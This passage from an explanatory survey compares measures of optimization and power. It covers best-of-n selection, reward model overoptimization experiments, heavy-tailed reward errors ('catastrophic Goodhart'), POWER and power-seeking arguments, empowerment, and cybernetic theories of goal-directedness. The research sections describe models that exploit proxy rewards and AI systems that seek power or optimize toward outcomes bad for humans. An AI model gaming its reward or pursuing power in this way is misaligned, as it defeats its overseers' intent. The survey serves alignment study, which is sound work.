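KL = ∫₀¹ n t^(n−1) ln[n t^(n−1)] dt = ln n + (n − 1)·E[ln t] = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats,

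because the average of ln t for the winning response is −1/n.

For n = 16 this comes to 1.84 nats, or about 2.65 bits. But one could also say that choosing one response out of 16 takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. And the average of Yudkowsky's score over the possible winners is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16) / ln 2 ≈ 4.88 bits

The same process therefore has three different values in bits, given by log₂ n, the KL divergence and Yudkowsky's average score. By the identity at the start of this section, a process that always lands in the top sixteenth of the default distribution has a divergence of 4 bits. The best of 16 draws lands there only 64% of the time, so its divergence is smaller. Its average score exceeds 4 bits because a few very lucky draws score extremely high. With no selection (n = 1), the KL divergence is zero but the average score is already 1.44 bits. For large n, the KL divergence stays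 about 1.44 bits below log₂ n and the average score about 0.83 bits above it. These gaps become a smaller share of the total as n grows, but they are a large part of it for the values of n that people often use.

The KL formula for best-of-n is only an upper bound on the true divergence, although many earlier papers treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one good and one bad. Best-of-n picks the bad one only if all n draws are bad, which happens with probability 2^−n. The true divergence therefore never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

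The formula is accurate when n draws rarely contain the same response twice. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. For n = 16 and δ equal to one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. Long answers usually meet this condition, but yes-or-no answers do not. Beirami and colleagues also proved that the best of n responses beats a fresh draw from the original model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% for n = 16.

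Whichever of the three figures one uses, the number of candidates needed rises quickly as selection gets stricter. *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (Wentworth, 2021) discusses this for recruitment. Finding someone with above-median skill in mathematics takes one bit of search. Requiring above-median writing as well adds about one more, or slightly less because the skills are correlated. In general, k bits require about 2^k candidates, so testing everyone in a world of ten billion people yields only about 33 bits. Training has no such ceiling in principle, because the times needed to learn independent skills add rather than multiply. Wentworth adds that schools and companies mostly select anyway, because they don't know how to train, and a test good enough to guide training can also be used for selection.

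The same ceiling applies to language models. Reaching a KL divergence of 30 nats by best-of-n would take roughly 30 trillion samples per answer. Reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely, can reach that divergence with far fewer samples.

### Overoptimization experiments

A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, so optimizing against it too hard can make responses worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million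 and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell. With d = √KL, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence, the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance.

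KL divergence predicted the results well within each method but not between methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it through over-optimization. In best-of-n, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas in reinforcement learning it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A model can change in ways unrelated to reward, which adds divergence without increasing reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. In a comment on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, one of the researchers said they had used KL mostly because earlier work did.

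The two methods looked more alike when the researchers measured optimization by the proxy score, although reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak gold score. Garrabrant's measure would have the same effect. If the proxy reward is the utility function, the measure depends on the optimized model only through its average proxy reward, so two methods that reach the same average from the same starting model get the same score. The extra KL from reinforcement learning would not add to its score. This removes the discrepancy in KL but not the remaining difference in gold score, which depends on how a method raises the proxy score.

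*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's responses. However, *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that KL divergence can be misleading even within one method. Its experiments used reinforcement learning that rewards varied responses instead of penalizing distance from the original model. At similar KL values, a model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimized severely, while a smaller and a larger model from the same family did not immediately collapse.

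Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-n never does harm.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL divergence in nats, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the expected gain in true reward is at most

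σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K explains why rewards tend to grow like √KL at first. For the best of 16 responses, it allows a gain of at most 1.92σ, and a perfect judge of normally distributed rewards would achieve 1.77σ. The other part limits the gain from M comparisons, however far optimization moves the model. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), further optimization can't be relied on to help, because the data don't contain enough information to identify the best responses.

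Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. This peak grew very slowly, approximately in line with √(ln M). Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) only from 3.2 to 3.6. The exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness, because plain ln M fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), though the larger proxies favoured the square root. As in 2022, the gold model is a stand-in for people.

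### Heavy-tailed errors

The bound σ√(2K) implies that a small KL divergence can produce only a small gain. It assumes a normal distribution, in which extreme values are extremely rare. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, an arbitrarily small divergence can produce an arbitrarily high proxy reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and examined the consequences for training with a KL penalty.

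Suppose, for example, that the proxy overrates a response by more than t with probability 1/t² by default. Errors above a million then have a probability of 10^−12. A model that produces responses with such errors once in 100,000 times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average proxy reward by at least 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats because the model's behavior rarely changes. Producing even larger errors less often gives the same gain with less divergence. If errors were normally distributed, the divergence would increase instead, because the default probability of larger errors falls much faster.

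Such a model has a very high proxy reward but is no more useful than the original. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because the model hardly diverges from the original. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. By contrast, they also proved that if the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty lets true utility grow without limit.

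Kwa and colleagues obtained similar results without a KL penalty, under slightly stronger assumptions, for an optimizer that picks at random among all responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. This is the conditioning operation from the start of the section, so its divergence equals the Yudkowsky score of the threshold. With heavy-tailed errors, raising the threshold can increase the number of bits without limit while the expected true utility returns to its default value. One therefore cannot infer the gain in the real objective from the bits of optimization for a proxy without also knowing how the errors are distributed.

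Kwa and colleagues tested for heavy-tailed errors in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The rewards mostly looked close to normally distributed, though one test was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for texts with exceptionally high reward. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have moved a language model about 13 nats from its default distribution and raised the average reward by only 0.026. These results suggest that the two reward models have light-tailed errors. But the errors are probably not independent of true quality, so the reassuring theorem about light-tailed errors, which assumes independence, does not strictly apply. Later reward signals may also have different tails.

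### Optimizing power as a parameter

Cross and colleagues, whose railway junction appeared earlier, treat optimizing power as an input. They define an optimizer as a map Ω that takes a power k ≥ 0, a value function g and a default distribution p, and returns a new distribution Ω_k(g, p). It must have four properties:

1. At k = 0, the distribution is still p.
2. The expected value of g never falls as k increases.
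3. As k goes to infinity, the probability that g exceeds M approaches 1, for every M below the highest possible value of g.
4. As k goes to infinity, the expected value of g approaches that highest value.

If g is bounded, the third and fourth properties are equivalent. If g has no upper limit, the third property excludes processes that nearly always produce worthless outcomes and very rarely produce extremely valuable ones. The heavy-tailed models above get their high average reward from such rare outcomes.

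The Boltzmann rule meets all four conditions. When developers train a language model to maximize reward minus β times the KL divergence, the ideal result is the Boltzmann distribution with k = 1/β, so a weaker penalty means a more powerful optimizer. In the railway example, k = 1 moves the distribution by 0.03 bits, k = 10 by 0.95 and k = 50 by 1.94. The limit as k grows is 2 bits because there are four equally likely settings.

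But k has a meaning only once someone has fixed the map and the scale of values, so it cannot measure the optimization power of an unknown system. If we multiply all the values by ten, the same behaviour corresponds to a k one tenth as large. The definition also allows an optimizer that chooses the best outcome for every k above zero, in which case k = 0.001 and k = 1,000 describe identical behaviour.

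This does not matter for the paper's theorems, which concern only the limit of unlimited power. One theorem applies to a world where states vary continuously and human values vary continuously with them. For any limit, however strict, on how often an AI's values may differ noticeably from human ones on randomly sampled states, some value function meets the limit yet leads every optimizer to the worst outcome for humans as k grows. The proof constructs this function by adding a very thin spike to the human value function at its lowest point. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that such a function is not particularly natural, and that they show only that it exists, not that training is likely to produce it.

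## Measuring what a system changes by its presence

In the measures so far, the observer supplies the default distribution. Another way to get a baseline is to remove, freeze or alter the system. The score compares the result with what actually happened, so it depends on what replaces the system, and it is unclear whether any replacement is neutral.

### Counterfactual optimization

Some systems move up an ordering without any help. Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* therefore subtracts the movement that would be typical anyway. Let f_t(x) be the state that x turns into after time t. Counterfactual optimization is the gain in bits along one trajectory minus the average gain over a set S of starting states:

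OP_cf(x, t) = [OP(f_t(x)) − OP(x)] − average over s in S of [OP(f_t(s)) − OP(s)]

Suppose a river would carry a log from X4 to X5 in an hour, but a boatman tows it to X7 instead. The log gains 2 bits. It would have gained 0.42 bits from the current alone, so the counterfactual optimization is 1.58 bits.

This assumes that S contains only states without a boatman. Altair suggests that S could be all possible starting states or a sample of them, but if S consists of the trajectories being scored, the scores always average zero. In the valley with eight zones, where every ball ends in X7, the average gain is 1.91 bits, so a ball that starts in X0 scores 1.09 bits and one that starts in X6 scores −0.91, although the same slope moves both. To measure the valley's effect, one has to include other landscapes in S.

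Something can also make a large counterfactual difference without being an optimizer. A bottle soon loses its water without its cap, but a commenter on *The optimization toolbox* argued that the cap isn't an optimizer, because it stops keeping the water in if its surroundings change.

### Locating an optimizer

Dovetail uses "optimizer" for the region of a system to which one can attribute the system's optimization. Altair proposes to find this region by experiment, using the example of Conway's Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells, each on or off, in which a fixed rule determines a cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. A "glider" is a small pattern that travels across the grid, and a "glider gun" keeps producing new ones. Altair would rank the states of the board by how many gliders they contain, then flip one cell, run the board for 1,000 generations,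 count the gliders, and repeat this from the original board for every other cell. If flipping a cell ruins the production of gliders, that cell is part of the optimizer.

Altair had not run this experiment, but expected a sharp division in which most flips either stop production almost entirely or do no harm.

The procedure can wrongly count the absence of a threat as part of the optimizer. A glider has five live cells, so flipping five suitable cells in an empty corner creates a glider that can fly into the gun and wreck it. Altair compares this glider to an asteroid, and doesn't count the empty corner as part of the gun. Flipping one cell at a time avoids most such cases. In the Game of Life, a lone live cell dies in the next generation, so single flips far from the gun have no effect.

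Altair concludes that evolution is a non-localized optimizer, meaning that it has no particular location. If a disaster destroyed any one square mile of the Earth's surface, the surrounding life would eventually fill it again.

### Damping disturbances

Bostock (2023), in *Mathematically-Defined Optimization Captures A Lot of Useful Information*, asks how much a component reduces the effect of a small disturbance. The setting is a causal network, a set of variables linked by arrows from causes to effects. Let n be an earlier variable, m a later one and A the component:

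Op(A; n, m) = −log₂ | (dm/dn with A responding) / (dm/dn with A frozen) |

"Frozen" means that A does exactly what it would have done without the disturbance.

Take a perfectly insulated room whose thermostat removes a tenth of the gap between the actual temperature r and 20 degrees every minute:

r(t+1) = r(t) − 0.1·(r(t) − 20)

Suppose opening a hot oven warms a room by one degree, and the thermostat removes a tenth of the gap between the room's temperature and its target each minute. About 0.12 degrees (0.9^20) of the disturbance is left after 20 minutes. If the thermostat instead repeats the heating and cooling it would have done with the oven closed, the whole extra degree remains. The ratio is about 0.12, and its negative base-2 logarithm gives the thermostat a score of 3.04 bits. A thermostat that removes a fifth of the gap each minute scores 6.44 bits.

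The frozen comparison separates the thermostat's effect from what the room does by itself. Suppose the room also leaks heat, which removes 5% of any disturbance per minute. With the original thermostat, about 0.04 degrees remain after 20 minutes, a reduction of 4.7 bits. But leakage alone would have left 0.36 degrees, so only 3.2 bits are due to the thermostat.

Bostock points out that a component scores zero if it receives no information about the disturbance, because freezing it doesn't change how it behaves. A heater with a broken sensor therefore scores zero however much heat it produces. A component that amplifies disturbances has a negative score. The formula needs no preference ordering, so a thermostat set to a deadly 60 degrees can score as high as one set to 20.

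The measure is local because it uses derivatives. A heater already at full power in a freezing room scores zero, because a slightly colder room wouldn't change its output. For a single dimension, Bostock addresses this by adding up the effect over a range of starting points. If a thermostat can change the temperature by at most one degree per minute, rooms that start between 0 and 40 degrees will be between 10 and 30 after ten minutes. The thermostat has removed 20 degrees of variation, which is a sensible measure of its power. But the measure is in degrees, so one cannot compare it with the power of a system that controls something else.

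### Scrambling what a system knows

One can also destroy a system's information about its surroundings instead of freezing it. Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed this in *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics* (2018). If x is the initial state of the system and y that of its environment, the intervention replaces their joint distribution p(x, y) with p(x)p(y). The system and environment each keep the same probabilities over their own states, but neither carries any information about the other.

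Kolchinsky and Wolpert then compare the system's later viability with and without scrambling. They define viability as negative entropy, on the view that a living thing stays within a small range of states while a dead one decays into a much larger range. The value of the information is the viability lost when it is scrambled. One can also scramble only part of the information, and they define semantic information as the smallest amount that must be left intact to preserve the original viability.

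For example, suppose food lies to an animal's left or right with equal probability, and the animal remembers which. It also remembers which of eight stars was brightest, which makes no difference to its survival. It therefore has 4 bits of information about its environment. If it finds the food, it ends up in one of 16 equally likely living states, with an entropy of 4 bits. If it starves, it ends up in one of 1,024 equally likely dead states, with an entropy of 10 bits. After scrambling, it starves half the time, and the final entropy is

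1 + ½·4 + ½·10 = 8 bits

The information increases viability by 4 bits. Scrambling only the memory of the star doesn't reduce viability, so just 1 of the 4 bits is semantic. A stone also keeps its shape for a long time, but it needs no information to do this and therefore has no semantic information.

This measure suits organisms better than optimizers in general, because it defines the goal as survival. A homing missile's information about its target would count as harmful, since hitting the target destroys the missile.

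### Empowerment

Other measures ask what an agent *could* change. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, were looking for a quantity that would be useful to any organism, and noticed that sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options. They treat the path from an agent's actions to its later sensations as a communication channel. Its capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions can produce:

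E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of n actions and S is what the agent senses afterwards. Only effects the agent can sense count towards its empowerment. If a patient can make a certain neuron fire but never senses any result, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can see the effect.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that when every action has one definite result, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. In their example, an agent on a grid can move north, east, south or west, or stay where it is. It can reach 5 cells in one step and 13 in two when it starts in the open, but only 3 and 6 when it starts in a corner.

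| Position | One step (bits) | Two steps (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 2.32 | 3.70 |
| Corner | 1.58 | 2.58 |

There are 25 sequences of two actions, but many end in the same cell as another sequence, so they don't add to the agent's empowerment. An agent that never moves has the same empowerment as one that moves around, because empowerment measures potential influence. If a strong wind carries the agent to a random cell whatever it does, its empowerment is zero.

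Empowerment doesn't depend on a goal, so it also includes influence that nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case where a person has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it, and a robot decides which controls work. If the robot enables a board of seven useless switches, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8³ possible courses of events, or 9 bits of empowerment. If it instead enables the controls that lead to the goals, the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 courses of events, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment would therefore choose the useless switches.

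### POWER and the distribution over goals

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a measure called POWER, which averages over many possible goals. A goal here is a reward function R, which assigns a reward to every state. The agent values later rewards less, by a factor γ < 1 per step, and V*_R(s) is the most total reward it can obtain from state s onwards. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the definition as

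POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Let the rewards of all states be independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever, so its POWER is the average reward, 0.5. If the agent can choose one of three states and stay in it forever, its POWER is the average of the largest of three rewards, 0.75.

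These numbers depend on the distribution over goals. If every goal gives the off state a reward of 1 and the other rewards are unchanged, the off state has a POWER of 1, while the state with three options still has 0.75. Turner and colleagues address this by considering every way of permuting the rewards among states. They prove that, for any starting distribution, at least as many of these permutations favour the state with more options as favour the one with fewer. Thorstad objects that an agent's behaviour depends on its actual values, and that it's hard to infer much about these from what would happen if one permuted them.

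Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how one counts states. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If the agent can choose among 100 such states with independent rewards, Dreamland's POWER is 0.99. If the agent instead values all these states about equally, as one could argue a sensible agent would, POWER falls back to about 0.5, but then the assumption that more states mean more valuable options no longer holds.

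Comparing only the sets of futures an agent can bring about avoids the need for a distribution over goals. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) ranks one state at least as high as another if it offers every future that the other does. It is then at least as good for every utility function. But this leaves many pairs unranked, such as a wealthy person who cannot leave the house and a poor one who can travel. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) argues that no notion of power that is useful for most goals can rank all of an agent's options. The ranking is more informative when some options offer absolute or nearly absolute power.

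Oberman fills the gaps with two measures, for the case of a person who follows an AI's advice with probability ε. The person's power is the value, by their own utility function, that they can guarantee whatever the AI says. The AI's power is the most it can change the probability of any event from its default (the total variation distance). Suppose the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the person follows advice 30% of the time, they can guarantee 0.7, and the AI can change the probability of any event in a single step by at most 30 percentage points. Neither measure requires a distribution over goals, but the first requires a known utility function and the second requires a default course of events. Oberman keeps that default fixed, even though people who rely on advice may lose the ability to do without it.

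Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a measure by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham that needs a list of possible goals but no probabilities for them. If C_g is the probability that a person would achieve goal g by pursuing it, their power is

I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ

An exponent ζ above 1 favours reliable success. With ζ = 2, one certain goal scores 0, while two goals with a 50% chance each score −1. The controls that lead to all four goals score 2, and the useless switches score minus infinity, so this measure gets the earlier example right. But the list of goals acts partly like a probability distribution. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the formula can be interpreted as treating all goals as equally probable. Splitting "drink tea" into "drink green tea" and "drink black tea" raises the score of a person who can certainly do either, even though their abilities haven't changed.

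### Luck, few options and backups

Three simple cases show how much these measures differ. A gambler bets on one of eight numbers at random and wins. A chess grandmaster has two legal moves, one winning and one losing, and plays the winning one. A guard closes a floodgate when the river rises, but a backup guard would have closed it just as well if the first had failed. The baseline is a random choice for the gambler and the grandmaster, and the same river without that guard for the guard. POWER again uses independent, uniform rewards for the possible results.

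| Measure | Lucky gambler | Grandmaster | Guard with backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual optimization | 2.63 bits | 0.5 bits | 0 |
| Damping of disturbances | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Viability lost by scrambling | 0 | positive if survival depends on the game | 0 |
| Empowerment over the result | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| POWER | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Deviation from the default | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Counterfactual optimization rewards the gambler because it scores a single trajectory. Over many bets, the average would be zero. The perturbation test makes a similar mistake, since changing the chosen number would ruin the win and so make the number look like part of an optimizer. The other measures give the gambler no credit for the win, because the bet neither responded to the winning number nor affected the odds. (The prize money may well raise the gambler's empowerment and POWER afterwards.)

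Empowerment and POWER would be the same for a beginner in the grandmaster's position. Both assume that the agent makes the best use of its options, by their respective standards, so they depend on the position and not on who is playing. Counterfactual optimization distinguishes the grandmaster from a beginner who moves at random, but its value is half a bit whether the winning move was obvious or took an hour to find. Damping is undefined because a choice between two moves has no derivative.

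The guard can't affect the flood, so the guard's POWER of 0.5 is the same as that of an agent without any choices. It isn't zero because POWER also counts value that the agent would receive anyway. Oberman avoids this by requiring that a measure of power track steering and not luck.

The zeros in the last column are correct, since nothing would change if this guard alone were absent, but they are misleading about who prevented the flood. The backup guard also scores zero, yet the town would flood if both were absent. Treating the two guards as one system solves the problem here, but only because we already know that they belong together. In an unfamiliar system, a search that alters one part at a time could miss every part that has a backup. Altering several parts at once would reveal them, but there are far more combinations to test, and some will have large effects without optimizing anything,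 as an asteroid does.

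## Goal-directed behaviour in cybernetics and philosophy

Most of the measures described so far require the observer to supply a goal, or at least a ranking of outcomes. From the 1940s onwards, engineers, biologists and philosophers tried to find goals in behaviour itself. They wanted to call a homing torpedo goal-directed without crediting it with a mind or supposing that the eventual hit causes the earlier turns.

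### Purpose as negative feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an essay by a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer, started much of the debate. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to the wartime attempt by two of them to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The essay considers objects only from outside, through the relation between what affects them and what they do. Behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A roulette wheel has no purpose in this sense, and neither does a clock, which runs in an orderly way but has no final condition to reach. A target-seeking torpedo has a purpose of its own, whereas a gun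 can fire at random, so any goal belongs to the person using it.

The torpedo works by negative feedback. Its distance from the goal controls its behaviour, and the resulting movement reduces that distance. Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that all purposeful behaviour needs a signal from the goal at some time, but the signal may stop before the movement begins. A frog, for example, strikes at a fly too quickly for its eyes to correct the strike. They reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour that feedback guides as it happens, and they rank some of this behaviour by how much prediction it takes. An amoeba follows a source without predicting its path, while a cat runs to where the mouse will be.

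Feedback does not guarantee that a system will reach its goal. If the thermostat in the previous section overcorrected, changing the temperature every minute by 2.5 times the gap to its target, a room one degree too warm would be 1.5 degrees too cold after one minute, 2.25 too warm after two and about 3.4 too cold after three. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth.

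The philosopher Richard Taylor criticized the essay's definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He noted that if behaviour is any change of an object relative to its surroundings, a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. He also complained that the essay never defines "correlation", and took the word to mean any mutual relationship. On that reading, a stone that rolls downhill and stops against a wall has reached a definite correlation with the wall, so only the vague phrase about what one can interpret as a goal keeps the stone's behaviour from counting as purposeful.

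Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the essay. They also distinguished a machine's goal from its designer's. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) cites an example from their reply of a weapon that homes in on innocent people, though its designer never intended it to.

### Directive correlation

Gerd Sommerhoff's book *Analytical Biology* (1950) offered a more exact definition, which does not mention feedback. It involves three successive times:

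- At time t₀, some variable has the value c. Sommerhoff called it the coenetic variable, meaning a shared cause.
- At time t₁, the environment is in a condition E(c) and the system makes a response R(c). Both depend on c.
- At time t₂, an outcome G occurs, which Sommerhoff called the focal condition.

The response is directively correlated with the environment, with respect to G, if there is a set C of possible values of c such that

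1. changing c within C changes both E(c) and R(c),
2. every matching pair, E(c) with R(c), leads to G, and
3. no mismatched pair, E(c) with R(c′), leads to G.

Suppose an aircraft passes over a marker at v metres per second and holds its course and speed. Five seconds later, when the aircraft is 5v metres past the marker, a gun fires a shell that takes ten seconds to arrive. To hit the aircraft, the gun must aim 15v metres past the marker. If the speed is 100 metres per second, the aircraft is 500 metres past the marker when the gun fires, and the gun must aim at 1,500 metres. If the speed is 120, these distances are 600 and 1,800 metres, so a shell aimed at 1,500 metres misses by 300. The speed at the marker is the shared cause of the aircraft's later position and, through the gunner's instruments, the gun's aim.

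The gun is goal-directed by this definition because it would still have hit the aircraft if the aircraft's speed had been different; a single hit is not enough. The gun needs no further signal from the aircraft after the instruments have read its speed, so the definition also covers the frog's strike.

The range of variation the system can tolerate gives the degree of directive correlation. If the gun can aim anywhere from 1,200 to 3,000 metres past the marker, it can hit targets moving at 80 to 200 metres per second, a range of 120 metres per second. A gun fixed to aim 1,500 metres past the marker also hits when the speed happens to be 100 metres per second, but it has no directive correlation because its aim doesn't depend on the speed.

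This degree applies only to one variable, the aircraft's speed. The same gun may fail completely if a crosswind blows and its instruments don't measure wind. The degree also has units, here metres per second, which is a drawback it shares with Bostock's range of temperatures. Converting the range to a share of cases would remove the units but require a probability distribution over speeds. If all speeds from 50 to 250 are equally likely, the gun copes with 60% of them, but if aircraft always fly between 80 and 200, it copes with all of them.

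ashby.info's *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*, an index to the notebooks of the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, lists attempts from 1958 and 1959 to restate the idea in set theory. Ashby is better known for a law about how much variety a regulator needs.

### Plasticity and persistence

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite had asked a simpler question in 1947: under how many different circumstances does the behaviour reach the goal? For a system that starts in state s, let f be a set of surrounding conditions. Braithwaite's "variancy" is

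V = {f : the chain of events from s under f ends in G}

The behaviour is plastic if V has more than one member. Unlike Sommerhoff's definition, this one does not require a response that is distinct from the conditions it meets.

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel based the best-known version of the approach on plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach its goal by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if, within limits, it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. A falcon is plastic because it can reach its prey from anywhere in a field, and persistent because it changes course when the prey moves. The frog's strike is plastic, since the frog can aim in many directions, but it is not persistent once under way. Flint's wide basin of attraction and robustness to perturbation closely resemble these two properties.

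Nagel's main example was the water in human blood, which stays at about 90%. When a person drinks, the kidneys remove more water and the muscles release less, and the reverse happens when the person sweats. This description doesn't use the word "goal", which is what Nagel wanted from an analysis of goals.

### Goals that systems never reach

An alchemist searching for the philosopher's stone has a goal, but there is no stone to become correlated with or receive signals from. Israel Scheffler examined these theories in 1959 and called this the difficulty of the missing goal-object. A similar problem can arise when the goal exists. If a torpedo overcorrects and misses every time, a theory that identifies goals by the outcomes a system reliably reaches will assign it no goal, or the wrong one.

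Without the requirement that the system succeeds, too many goals fit the same behaviour. In Scheffler's example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse appears. Its crouching fits both the goal of catching a mouse and the goal of catching a bird.

The natural repair is to say that the cat is after a mouse if it *would* catch one that came out. Tugby shows that this has the same problem as defining properties such as fragility by what would happen if one struck the object. Suppose the cat's owner would offer it salmon just as a mouse appeared. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse, although it is waiting for one now. One can exclude this case by requiring the cat's relevant properties to stay the same, as David Lewis did for dispositions, but outside interference remains possible. For example, a bird of prey might always miss because its targets cast confusing shadows.

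The repair also assigns the cat goals it doesn't have. The cat would also pursue a bowl of cream if someone put one down, but as Scheffler pointed out, this does not make cream the goal of its crouching. Offering mouse and cream together would show which the cat prefers, but not what it is waiting for.

Andrew Woodfield considered adding the condition that the system would reach the goal if there were no obstacles. But a complete list of obstacles might never end, and if an obstacle is anything that prevents the system from reaching the goal, the condition is trivially true. Tugby suspects that goal-directedness cannot be reduced to facts about what a system would do, and explores the idea that it is a real power of the system that explains those facts. This allows a failing system to have a goal, but does not provide a test for finding out which goal it has.

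### Pendulums and marbles

Some systems that nobody regards as goal-directed also have plasticity and persistence, such as a marble in a bowl or a damped pendulum. Nagel accepted that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium has both properties, and that a concept covering all these processes would be superfluous.

Nagel therefore added a condition of independence, which *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) traces to Sommerhoff. Within limits, any value of one variable governing the system must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The gun meets this condition because it can point in any direction wherever the aircraft is, but the marble does not, because the laws of physics fix the force on it given its position.

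It is less clear which variables have to be independent. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tries several readings and some related conditions, and finds a counterexample to each.

| Added condition | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with temperature passes |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes |
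| The restoring forces are also coordinated | Blood regulation fails, because kidneys and muscles each respond only to the water level |
| Restoring forces are independent of deflecting forces | Most goal-directed systems fail, because they balance the two |
| The two are independent apart from the balance that the system itself creates | The marble passes, because smashing the bowl destroys the balance |
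| The causal link between the two is not simple and direct | A sufficiently elaborate chain of pendulums passes |

Nagel's condition about a balance that the system itself creates was a reply to Woodfield, who had pointed out that well-functioning systems match their corrections to disturbances. His example was a Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates a steam engine. With the governor disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the match between them comes from how the machine is put together and not from a law of nature alone. Bedau answers that the marble also needs an intact bowl. He seems right about the wording of the condition, but the governor still differs from the bowl in having a separate part that responds to the engine's speed.

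Bedau argues that the marble has no goal because its behaviour is of no value to anything. If an animal had a marble in a bowl as an organ of balance, the same movements would be part of a goal-directed system, because they would benefit the animal. This account explains the marble but has difficulty with the weapon that hunts innocent people, which seems to have a goal even though it may benefit nobody.

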